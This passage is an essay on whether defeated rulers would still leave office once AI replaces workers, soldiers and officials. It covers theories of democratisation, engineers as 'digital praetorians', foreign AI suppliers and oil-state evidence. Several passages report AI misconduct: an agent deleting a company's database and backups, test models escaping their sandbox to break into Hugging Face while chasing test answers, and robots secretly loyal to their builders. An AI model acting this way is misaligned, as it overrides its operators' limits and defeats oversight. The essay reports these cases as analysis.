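*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) goes further than Przeworski and assumes that citizens have no power over the ruler except their votes. In its model, the leader worries that insiders, the other members of the ruling group, may stage a coup. He can share money with them, but not everything that comes with being leader. A coup often ends in the death of either the leader or the plotter, whereas an election gives insiders a peaceful chance to become leader.

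Voters can't remove a leader who ignores a defeat, but they won't re-elect him, because they at least slightly prefer leaders who respect results. He can then no longer offer insiders a peaceful route to power and faces the danger of coups for as long as he rules, so leaving office may be the better choice.

Bidner and colleagues offer the clearest example of a theory in which losers leave even though workers and taxpayers can't hurt them. They point to sub-Saharan Africa, where 9 of 47 countries held competitive elections between 1985 and 1989. From 1990 to 1994, 38 did, and elections replaced 11 incumbents, although 37 of the 47 countries were still not full democracies. So losers sometimes leave where few formal checks bind them. But a country with weak courts and a weak legislature may still have strikes, protests and hesitant soldiers, and the figures don't rule out that these helped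 push the incumbents out.

The theory would hold up much better if machines replaced factory and office workers than if they replaced the leader's guards. Machines that protected only the leader would remove the threat of coups that makes elections attractive to him. In the model, a lasting fall in the resources a leader can hand out may also push him towards elections, because he can no longer buy enough loyalty. A state that grew rich from AI would have more to hand out, which would weaken this reason for holding elections.

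People who help a leader win power have reason to fear that he won't reward them afterwards. The economist Roger Myerson (2008) argues that a leader can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that could bring him down if he cheats them. A leader who relied on machines would have fewer supporters to reassure, so he would have less reason to accept this check.

Ansell and Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, focus on rivalry between the old elite and the newly rich. In their theory, merchants and industrialists who grow wealthy under an autocracy come to fear that the state will seize their wealth, which makes them more likely to press for political reforms that would protect them. The theory doesn't require a threat from the poor. Boix expects income inequality to make democracy less likely, but Ansell and Samuels think it can be a sign that new groups are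 rising and will soon demand a share of power.

The owners of AI companies might look like the next such group. A ruler could take a great deal from them by nationalising their data centres, and they would have the money to organise against him. A defeated president who stayed in office would have shown that the law didn't bind him, so they might well want him gone.

Owners would have much less reason to want everyone else to vote. In the worked example from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, citizens with some income chose a tax of 50 per cent. If automation left them with no income, they would choose 100 per cent, which would leave each owner with no more than anyone else. Owners might therefore prefer an electorate of people with property, much like Britain's after 1832, and courts that protected property. Elite rivalry could still lead to peaceful transfers of power after ordinary people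 had lost the vote.

That depends on the owners staying independent of the ruler or divided. If a few of them could buy his protection, they wouldn't need a constitution to get it.

All of these theories also assume that rulers know what they are doing. Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and finds that deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third. He attributes many transitions to autocrats' errors, and Milošević's decision to call an early election he was sure of winning looks like such an error. Von Knebel expects AI to help autocrats process information and make decisions. If it does, transitions that result from a ruler's mistakes might become rarer, even if citizens keep all their leverage.

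### Norms and habit

Perhaps losers leave because they think they should. A politician who has spent thirty years in a democracy may never seriously consider staying, just as most people don't calculate the risk of arrest before deciding not to steal. Such a norm doesn't depend on strikes or mutinies, so it could survive even if they were no longer a threat.

Przeworski wrote in the 1999 essay that he knew of no evidence for one version of the idea, that people who take part in a vote feel bound by the result. More recently he has given values a larger role. He calls the possibility of choosing who governs "an extraordinarily strong value to which people adhere" in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Professor Przeworski*. But if citizens hold this value and the ruler doesn't, they still need a way to make him respect it.

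Fearon gives two reasons not to rely on virtuous rulers: power is very tempting, and fierce competition can convince almost any party that keeping its opponents out is right. A ruler may break the norm and sincerely believe that he is defending democracy.

The earlier example of a single loser's decision shows roughly how strong a norm would have to be. Keeping power was worth 100 to the loser and leaving was worth 40. If machines gave him a 90 per cent chance of keeping power, trying would be worth 90, and he would leave only if he valued respecting the result at more than 50. Some politicians surely care that much, but voters would have to elect them reliably, because a single leader who cared less might be enough to end peaceful transfers.

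Norms among enforcers would go when the enforcers did, unless somebody built an equivalent into the machines.

The strongest evidence for habit is Przeworski's finding that peaceful turnovers come faster once a country has had one. Before the first, an incumbent does not know what will happen to him if he leaves office. Przeworski recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that what mattered was not whether they won or lost but "what we would lose". Przeworski thinks that once somebody has left safely, later incumbents become more willing to face real competition, and that this is the main reason further turnovers are more likely.

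Losers could leave more often after each peaceful turnover even if nobody learned anything. If a defeated ruler always had a 90 per cent chance of leaving in half of all countries and a 30 per cent chance in the other half, 60 per cent of first losers would leave. The countries where they left would mostly be of the first kind, so 75 per cent of their next losers would leave, and after two peaceful turnovers the figure would be 84 per cent. This would look like a growing habit, but the rate would rise only because countries with unwilling rulers had dropped out of the count.

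If citizens' leverage is the lasting difference between the two kinds of country, a long record of peaceful turnover would not reliably predict what happens after automation.

Rulers who never lose make the record even harder to interpret. Bas and Stone point out that we see whether an incumbent accepts defeat only when he loses. Vladimir Putin's victories in Russia don't show whether he could have won a fair election but refused to hold one, or whether he would have refused to leave if he had lost.

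A better test would compare countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won, since these should be alike in most other ways. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2023) uses this method on national elections since 1945 and finds that turnovers improve a country's performance. The same comparison could show whether one turnover makes the next more likely. It would be less reliable where rulers falsify the count to turn a narrow defeat into a narrow win. Even a clear result would come from countries whose rulers needed their citizens, so it might not hold where rulers don't.

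### Whether these theories do without leverage

A defeated ruler might feel no duty to leave and have sole control of the machines that run the economy and enforce his orders. Under Przeworski's theory, he would have no reason to go, since he would lose little by fighting and would almost certainly win. Citizens could coordinate as Fearon describes, but they couldn't remove him. Nor would he need to fear the insiders in Bidner and colleagues' model. Of the explanations above, only a norm that he himself held would have made him leave.

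The result changes if a rival party has machines about as strong as the ruler's. Workers and human soldiers are still unnecessary, but fighting is risky and destructive again, so both parties may prefer to take turns in power. Przeworski's theory and the theories of elite rivalry can therefore work without citizens' leverage, as long as somebody else can punish the ruler for staying. Weingast's and Fearon's theories depend on that leverage, at least when the people resisting are ordinary citizens.

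A defender of the leverage theory could count rival parties, plotters and investors as further sources of leverage. But the theory would then amount to little more than the claim that losers leave when staying would be worse for them, and it would no longer predict that replacing workers and soldiers would end peaceful turnover. That prediction requires the narrower claim that workers, taxpayers and enforcers are the people who make staying worse than leaving.

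Even if the narrower claim is wrong, citizens may not benefit much from the turnovers that remain. Two parties with equal machine armies could alternate in office for decades without bloodshed. They might keep holding elections to decide whose turn it was, but they could toss Przeworski's coin instead, and citizens would have no way to object.

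## The view that dependence moves to other people

Machines that patrol a city or sort through its telephone calls need people to build and repair them and update their software. In *The AI Autocrat*, a Foreign Affairs article, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that a ruler who automates his regime will come to depend on these people instead of on his officials and police. They write about dictators, but a president who stayed in office after losing an election would need the same machines, and he would have less time to make sure that the people running them were loyal.

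### Loyalty and competence

Dictators have always needed censors, police officers, analysts and officials, any of whom may steal, lie, leak secrets or join a plot. Talented people are the most useful but also the most dangerous. A general who wins wars, for example, is well placed to seize power. Many rulers have therefore chosen loyal people over capable ones, and governed badly as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. The guardianship dilemma is the military version, but a ruler faces the same choice when he appoints a tax collector or a head of intelligence.

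Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody outside the palace plots to overthrow the ruler. A capable head of security would catch 90 per cent of such plots but has a 20 per cent chance of betraying the ruler himself. A mediocre one would catch only 60 per cent but has a 2 per cent chance of betraying him. If b is the chance of betrayal and d the share of plots caught, the ruler's chance of surviving the year is

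(1 − b) × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − d)).

| Who watches for plots | Plots caught | Chance of betrayal | Ruler's chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable official | 90% | 20% | 78% |
| Mediocre official | 60% | 2% | 86% |
| AI that needs no staff | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| AI run by engineers | 90% | 15% | 82% |

The ruler is safer with the mediocre official unless outside plots are more than about 58 per cent likely. AI seems to offer him the third row, competence without the risk of betrayal. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky describes two ways to achieve this: "agency alignment via monitoring", in which the ruler uses AI to watch his subordinates more closely, and "agency alignment via substitution", in which he uses it to replace them.

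China tried to monitor its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well, but some of the people flagged may have been innocent, and officials had as much reason to complain about false accusations as about true ones. In either case, officials could get rid of the system because local governments still needed them.

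In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's state-run Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, has since said that many of its presenters are artificial, with invented faces and voices. Meduza (2024) reported that she told an interviewer this was much cheaper than hiring real people. She has also pointed out that such presenters won't get arrested. But a network with artificial presenters still has editors, which was Ovsyannikova's job.

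Jie Lian, a researcher at Harvard, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that a regime can use AI to identify its opponents but still relies on henchmen to coerce them, and those henchmen can shirk, disobey or defect. If Lian is right, today's rulers may now depend on engineers as well as henchmen.

### Engineers who decide what the ruler sees

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which began as the Roman emperors' bodyguard and by the second century was selling the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they can change which threats the system flags, which posts it suppresses and whom it marks for arrest without anyone in the palace noticing.

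When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects future rulers to get such warnings from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

Imperial China had a similar problem with messengers. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes how the Tang emperors, after a great rebellion, had palace eunuchs carry military orders to commanders because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor would see first. By one traditional account, the head of their office became more powerful than the chancellor, although the emperor kept the formal right to decide everything.

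Niu is more worried about the AI system itself than about its engineers. Developers train many models to produce answers that people rate highly, which can teach a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. A dictator's advisers also have an incentive to agree with him when he is wrong. If his engineers trained a model to please him, it could be as loyal and as incompetent as his mediocre officials.

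In the last row of the table, the engineers are assumed to have a 15 per cent chance of betraying the ruler. He would then be less safe than with the mediocre official, and the AI would be worth having only if that chance were below about 11 per cent. This standard is hard to meet if many people have access. If any one of fifty engineers could disable the system, and each were 99 per cent reliable, the chance that at least one would disable it would be about 40 per cent.

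A careful ruler wouldn't give one engineer that much power. He could require several people to approve each change, or pay a rival team to check the first team's work. Rulers have long used these methods to guard against their own armies, and the drawback would probably be similar, since engineers who spend their time watching one another maintain the system less well.

Gunitsky and Schneier cite Russia as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It also gave them waivers from the mobilisation Putin ordered that September. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but the regime can't know in advance which ones and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole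 profession content.

The favours show that people with scarce skills can get concessions from a dictator, especially if they can move abroad, but not that the Kremlin feared sabotage. The same workers keep banks, telephone networks and ordinary businesses running, so a government at war under sanctions would want them to stay even if it had no surveillance system. The workers also got cheap mortgages and were kept from the front, but they won no political rights for themselves or anyone else.

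### Foreign suppliers

Most governments can't build the most advanced AI systems, so they have to rent them. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI's rapid progress will frustrate countries that hope to depend less on others. The United Arab Emirates plans to automate government, but it is getting its main data centre through a project with OpenAI, which will operate the centre with Oracle, another American company. Even in China, private companies build the leading models.

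Democracies have the same problem. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar warn in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that AI agents could give "unprecedented leverage over the state to a handful of firms". Some companies want governments to depend on them this much. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

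In early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company whose model, Claude, ran on the American military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After a week of open conflict between the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Amodei, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI agreed to supply the classified systems under terms that it said contained similar limits.

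Anthropic could withhold its own model, but the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. A supplier's refusal restrains a ruler only if its competitors refuse too or can't do the work. Police commanders face the same difficulty when they wonder whether their colleagues will obey, except that a company that refuses alone also loses a contract to a rival.

The government showed its power over suppliers again in June. Anthropic released a model called Fable on 9 June, and three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it. Schneier explains that the company cut off everybody because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. The government lifted the order, which also covered a second advanced model, on 30 June. A foreign ruler whose police depended on either model would have lost it for more than two weeks, even if Washington had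 no quarrel with him.

Gunitsky compares foreign suppliers to the foreign guards that rulers have used against coups for centuries. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangians, from northern Europe. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, an American, half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign guards have no following in the country and no relatives in rival factions. But the Varangians had nobody else to protect them, whereas an American AI company answers to the American government. A ruler who rents AI from such a company may therefore be safer from his own court but more vulnerable to the American government.

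He could avoid some of this by using an open model. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) points out that Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and modify. No supplier can switch off a copy on someone else's computers. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, is offering countries in the Global South models that respect "local values", though Global Voices doubts that they are good enough to find many buyers. A regime that ran its own copy would still need chips, and it would need more engineers of its own, so some of its dependence would shift from foreigners to its praetorians.

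Renting also lets the supplier see what a regime is doing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that two groups working for the Iranian regime had used Claude to monitor and profile about 6,400 Iranians in one year, according to Diario Las Américas' *La dictadura ya no necesita soplones*. Their results went into a central system, where each person's file included a section headed "action". The discovery may have embarrassed the regime, but it came after the regime had used Claude to build its files.

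### Servants that cannot be threatened

AI systems may also do things that neither the ruler nor the engineers intended. In April 2026 an AI agent doing a routine task for a company deleted the company's database and all its backups while trying to solve a problem it had run into. In July OpenAI gave its models a hacking test inside an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan say the models were trying to steal the test's answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the models seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

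Each agent pursued its task beyond the limits that its controllers had set or taken for granted, though neither refused an order. If a defeated president told such a system to keep protesters out of the capital, it might stop every train in the country, including those his own supporters used. Fear of such errors could make him less willing to try to stay in power.

But these errors wouldn't reliably protect citizens. The Serbian police at Kolubara left the miners unharmed because they chose to ignore their orders. An agent that misunderstands its instructions could just as easily do a crowd more harm as less. Rulers who fear unreliable machines may leave office sooner, but those who trust them too much may stay and do a great deal of damage before they fail. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that China may be dangerously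 overconfident in its ability to control the technology.

Rulers usually punish disobedience, as Milošević did when the first police commanders spoke out. Threats of dismissal or prison don't work on software. Veitch, a legal scholar, argues that sanctions neither motivate nor affect autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democratic ones.

However, a ruler doesn't need to frighten a machine if someone can retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI contained its agents once it discovered what they had done. Incidents like these fall well short of establishing Veitch's larger claim that AI is escaping the control of law and the state altogether. But to retrain a system, someone has to notice the fault and know how to correct it, so an unreliable system makes the ruler more dependent on his engineers.

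### A constraint that leaves citizens out

Even if Gunitsky and Schneier are right that rulers will always need somebody, a ruler who needs fifty engineers has to keep only fifty people content, and he can do that without running good schools or holding elections. Paying each of them $10 million a year would cost $500 million, about as much as Abu Dhabi's foreign battalion. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,081 informers within the country, by Diario Las Américas' count, which was too many people for any ruler to make rich.

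Lizzeri and Persico argue that favours can win over a small electorate but not a large one. This also applies to the people a ruler depends on, who are a kind of electorate. If AI reduced their number from hundreds of thousands to fifty, each would have more power and less reason to use it for anyone else's benefit.

Engineers might still side with the public. They have relatives and opinions, as police officers do, and fifty people can agree on a plan more easily than fifty thousand. But the ruler can also watch fifty people more easily. And if engineers resist by secretly delaying alerts or degrading a camera feed, this helps protesters that day, but the protesters may never find out, and so won't learn that the regime is weak. In Belgrade, by contrast, people could see that the police at Kolubara had ignored their orders, which made it safer for others to resist.

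A foreign patron has even less reason to act for the country's citizens. Washington imposed and lifted the June order for its own reasons. It could use the same power to make a defeated president leave, or it could keep his systems running in return for oil or a military base.

Insiders and patrons may therefore replace rulers without giving citizens any say. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, whose work Democracy Digest summarises, argue that mass protest has become the greatest threat to the typical dictatorship. They also find that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. If AI makes protests easier to prevent, insiders could become the main threat instead.

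Powerful insiders can even make a dictator treat citizens worse. An article in Fortune (2026) examines why about half of the autocracies that opened their economies then became more repressive. The author argues that officials and officers feared losing influence to new business owners and opposition leaders. Where these insiders were strong, the dictator couldn't risk losing their support, because they might stage a coup.

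Bidner and colleagues' theory, in which leaders accept elections because they fear coups, gives some reason for hope. But it applies only if insiders want to become leader themselves. Engineers may only want to be paid, in which case they could sell their services to the politician who offered the most, as the Praetorians did.

The engineers' employer could also take power directly. Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and then obey the people who made them. By replacing his soldiers with robots, the ruler would have removed people who might have defended him as well as people who might have refused to help him.

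Dependence on engineers may not last, either. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects them to become fully autonomous soon. If a system could maintain and retrain itself, the ruler would have to trust his engineers only until they finished building it, so they would have a strong reason to bargain before then. He would still need chips, spare parts and electricity afterwards, and if his country imported them, he would depend on foreign suppliers for longer than on his own engineers.

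## Evidence from states that do not live on taxes

Gunitsky and Schneier's praetorians mostly do not exist yet, but some rulers can already do without their citizens' taxes. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources other than taxes, such as oil rents or foreign aid. If rulers who lose elections leave office because taxpayers have leverage over them, peaceful turnover should be rarer in rentier states, and a democracy that begins to depend on oil revenue should be at risk of losing peaceful turnover.

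The usual argument starts from early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax had to accept representation in return. A ruler with an oilfield doesn't need to make that trade. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites research on the Middle East on both sides. One study of Jordan argued that demands for representation grew in the 1980s because foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad had fallen. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that taxation in the region had led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there but had not led to democracy.

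The large statistical studies measure how democratic a country is or whether its regime changes. None counts how many defeated rulers leave office, so they provide only indirect evidence about turnover.

### Oil exporters compared with other countries

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He estimated how a state's score depended on its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. He controlled for income per head, previous score, the Muslim share of the population and whether the state was a long-standing OECD member. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower as a result. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not.

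Oil exports lowered democracy scores more in poor countries than in rich ones. Suppose a country of 20 million people begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. In Ross's model, its democracy score falls by 0.93 over five years if income per head was $800 beforehand, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. The democracies most likely to live on AI revenue have incomes above $8,000 per head.

Ross also tested whether taxation explains oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits tended to be more democratic a year later, as the argument about taxpayers implies. But controlling for this share of revenue reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, so either most of the effect has another cause or his measure of taxation was too crude to capture it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years,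 which counts against any theory in which dependence on taxpayers sustains democracy for generations.

The bigger difficulty is that oil states resemble one another in other ways. Many are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that were undemocratic before they had oil. When Ross treated the peninsula as a special case, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent. When he compared each country only with itself at other times, he could no longer detect an effect. He mentions this in a footnote, but later researchers used the same kind of comparison in a much larger study.

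### Why a longer record gave a different answer

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published that study in 2011, using data from 1800 to 2006. They thought earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Andersen and Ross (2014) summarize the study in *The Big Oil Change*. Haber and Menaldo followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and found only eight where democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 countries the two rose and fell together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. In their main statistical test, which covered 163 countries, more oil went with slightly more democracy.

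Andersen and Ross reproduced the main result exactly from the same data, then allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after 1980 and found that it did. The table shows the same change with a simpler comparison, the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

| Period | Oil income below $100 per head | Oil income above $100 per head | Oil income above $500 per head |
|---|---|---|---|
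| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a country with little or no oil would have about a 53 per cent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, compared with about 27 per cent for an oil producer.

Andersen and Ross's explanation is that most governments received little of the oil money before the 1970s. A handful of Western companies controlled production and shipping and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Also, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949. Haber and Menaldo's long record therefore consists mostly of years in which oil could not have freed a ruler from taxpayers.

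Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. In the table, the rate for ordinary oil producers hardly moved while the rate for everyone else more than doubled, so oil states missed a wave of democratisation. Oil money may have protected their rulers from it, but the wave may also have been strongest in places that happened to have little oil, such as much of Eastern Europe. The statistical tests make the second explanation less likely. They compare each country with its own past and allow for democratisation elsewhere in its region, and they still show a harmful effect of oil after about 1980.

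The two teams also disagree about what to compare. Andersen and Ross fairly criticise Haber and Menaldo's 53 country histories for following each oil state on its own. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 while a similar country without oil goes from 30 to 60. The oil state's history alone would suggest that oil did no harm, even though the state gained 20 points less than the similar country. The criticism applies less to Haber and Menaldo's later tests, which compared oil states with neighbours that had no such resources. When Andersen and Ross repeated those tests with a break in 1980, oil again looked worse after 1980 in all four versions, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

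The effect they find is modest. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per head lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with the break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with the break in 1984. They report even smaller long-run effects, but they seem to have multiplied by the rate at which scores persist when the model requires dividing by one minus that rate. With that division, their estimates imply a long-run loss of about 2.5 points with the 1980 break.

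Ross has narrowed his claim over time. According to Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, his later review of the research concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This is easier to defend than the claim that oil makes countries less democratic in general, but it leaves open what happens when oil money reaches a country where leaders who lose elections already leave office.

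### Revenue that stabilises democracies too

In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009), Morrison suspected that oil money works like any other money a government can spend without taxing anyone. He measured this money as government spending minus tax revenue, so it includes foreign aid, the profits of state companies and borrowing. It paid for 27 per cent of government spending on average and 77 per cent in Bahrain.

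Morrison starts from the theories of Acemoglu, Robinson and Boix, in which the state has no money except what it takes from one group to give to another. He adds state income that does not come from taxes. In a dictatorship, the threat comes from poorer citizens, and the ruler can spend this income on them. In a democracy, the threat is a coup by the rich to escape taxation, and voters can tax the rich less because the state has this other income. In both cases, the people who might overthrow the regime have less reason to try.

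He tested this on 104 countries between 1973 and 2001. A fall in non-tax revenue per head from the 90th percentile to the 10th raised the chance of a regime change by 132 per cent in a dictatorship and by 1,171 per cent in a democracy. The second figure is so large partly because secure democracies seldom change regime. An increase of that size would raise a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, for example, to 3.8 per cent. A smaller fall, from the 75th percentile to the median, raised the chance by 30 per cent in a dictatorship and 125 per cent in a democracy.

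Government budgets moved as Morrison expected. His estimates imply that in a democracy where total spending stays the same, an extra dollar of non-tax revenue per person goes with about 28 cents less tax on incomes and profits in the long run. In a dictatorship, it goes with about 38 cents more spending on health, education, housing and welfare. Aid, state companies and borrowing all had similar effects on stability.

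If AI revenue worked the same way, it would entrench the existing regime. Dictatorships would be harder to remove, but a country where leaders who lose elections leave office would be less likely to become one. What kind of regime a country had when the money arrived would then matter most.

Stability may attract the money as well as result from it, because lenders and donors prefer governments that they expect to last. Morrison tries to deal with this by using the previous year's revenue and allowing for the regime's age and past upheavals. However, Andersen and Ross summarise several other studies as showing that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. Neither a stabilising effect nor the absence of one supports the prediction that a democracy will collapse once its government stops needing taxpayers.

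A larger gap in this evidence is that a regime can be stable without its ruler ever leaving office. Morrison counts a regime as changed when its score on a standard democracy scale moves by at least three points in either direction, or when a period of transition ends. A country could therefore count as stable for decades while the same party won every election. One of his checks comes closer to measuring turnover because it uses Przeworski's classification, under which a country is a democracy only if incumbents lose elections. Non-tax revenue was still associated with fewer regime changes, but the check combines democracies and dictatorships, so it can't show that incumbents who lost kept leaving office.

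The theory also leaves out the defeated president. It treats a coup by rich taxpayers as the danger to democracy, but oil might tempt the president himself to stay by making office more valuable. In the earlier example, a single loser left if his chance of success was below 40 per cent. Oil that doubled the value of holding on would lower that threshold to 20 per cent. But oil also makes leaving more valuable to a loser who expects to win again, because his party will control it later. In Fearon's formula, doubling the value of office for whoever holds it makes no difference. Oil matters if the winner can use the money to make sure that he never loses.

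### When oil pays instead of the rich

The political scientist Thad Dunning has built a model similar to Morrison's specifically for oil. His evidence comes partly from Latin America. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, he showed that oil-rich countries there had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

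A version of the earlier worked example shows how oil could make an elite more willing to accept democracy. The elite receives 600 of a total income of 1,000, and repression would cost it 20 per cent of its income, or 120. Voters want a flat tax to raise 300 for schools and clinics that the elite doesn't use. The elite would pay 180 of that, so it prefers repression. If oil revenue covered 200 of the 300, the elite would pay only 60 and would accept democracy.

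The result depends on who would get the oil money under a dictatorship. If the elite could keep all 200, it would have 680 under a dictatorship and 540 under democracy, so it would go back to repression. In this example, any expected share above 30 per cent would be enough for it to do so. Oil therefore makes democracy cheaper for the rich but also makes control of the state more valuable, and either effect can be larger. This may partly explain why researchers who average over many countries keep finding different results.

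Latin America's record is a serious problem for the claim that a state's independence from taxpayers must harm democracy. It does support the view of elections as a bargain between rich and poor, in countries where the rich had wealth of their own and the state had another source of money. But if the richest people owned the AI, its profits would be part of their income. Spending those profits on schools would mean taxing them, so they would expect democracy to cost them more.

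### Norway and Kuwait

Kuwait and Norway both export a great deal of oil. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of GDP in Kuwait and 13 per cent in Norway. By Ross's estimate, exports on that scale would lower Kuwait's democracy score by about 1.6 points and Norway's by about half a point. These effects are small compared with the distance between a ruling monarchy and a full democracy, so most of the difference between the two countries must have other causes.

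Much of the political difference between Norway and Kuwait existed before the oil. Norway had adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and given women the vote on the same terms as men in 1913, long before oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969. In Kuwait, one family had ruled since the eighteenth century when oil exports began in 1946, fifteen years before independence. Merchants had been the main check on that family. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait's merchants thus lost influence after the ruler found another source of money, much as the leverage theory predicts. But they were a small class, and Kuwaitis had never been able to vote the ruler out.

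The two countries also differ in who controls the money. Both have put oil income into large investment funds, and Kuwait started in 1953, decades before Norway. In Norway, parliament decides how much of the fund a government may spend each year, and under a 2001 guideline governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return. A party in office can't use the fund freely, so it has less to lose by leaving. In Kuwait, voters have elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws, but the emir appoints the prime minister and can dissolve parliament. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and in May 2024 the present emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Anyone who wants to share out AI revenue would face the same question of who can stop the payments.

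Norwegians have also kept nearly all their other leverage over the government. Most state revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, so the government still needs a great deal of tax from people who work. The economy would stop without those people, and the army relies on conscripts. Governments lost elections and left office in 2005, 2013 and 2021, but they still needed almost everyone. Norway shows that a large independent income does not end peaceful turnover by itself, but it can't show what would happen if the government also no longer needed Norwegians as workers or soldiers.

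Kuwait is a closer match for a society that could do without its citizens' work. Citizens pay no personal income tax. Most employed citizens work for the government, while foreigners, who are about two-thirds of the population, do most private-sector work. The state can deport foreign workers who cause trouble, so their labour gives citizens little leverage over the ruler. Yet Kuwaitis kept an elected parliament for much of the period after independence, and their rulers provided them with jobs, housing and health care. Drago and Laine could reply that the emir could suspend that parliament when he chose. A critic could answer that a ruler with so little need of his people's money or work would have had little reason to tolerate it for so long.

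### How far oil resembles AI

In Andersen and Ross's account, oil's political effects depended on the state's control of the revenue, but most AI companies today are private. If a government taxed their profits, the money would count as tax revenue in Morrison's study, and it would come from some of the richest people in the country. His theory would then predict that a democracy becomes less stable, because the owners would have more reason to want to end it. AI revenue would resemble oil revenue only if the state owned the systems or took most of the profit, as oil states did in the 1970s.

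When oil prices collapse, rulers who can't borrow enough may have to turn to their citizens for money. Morrison cites Nicolas van de Walle's argument that a shortage of money helped bring democracy to parts of Africa, where donors had become less willing to give aid to governments that abused human rights. With less to hand out, leaders found it harder to keep their supporters together. If AI revenue were steadier than oil revenue, citizens would have fewer such chances to press for democracy. But it might not be steadier, because competition could drive down the price of what AI systems produce, and a foreign supplier could cut off the systems.

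Foreign armies have also protected some oil rulers. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi troops out and restored the ruling family in 1991. Kuwait's oil was one of several reasons the coalition acted. A Gulf monarchy's survival is therefore partly evidence of its allies' support. A government that only rented AI from abroad would have nothing comparable to offer in return for protection.

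The most important difference is that oil replaces taxpayers but not the people who carry out orders. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces than other countries, but found no sign that they had more soldiers. They may have bought better equipment or paid their soldiers more, and his figures don't separate the two. Rulers of oil states still needed officers, clerks, police and oil workers. Strikers in Venezuela's oil industry used that dependence against Chávez.

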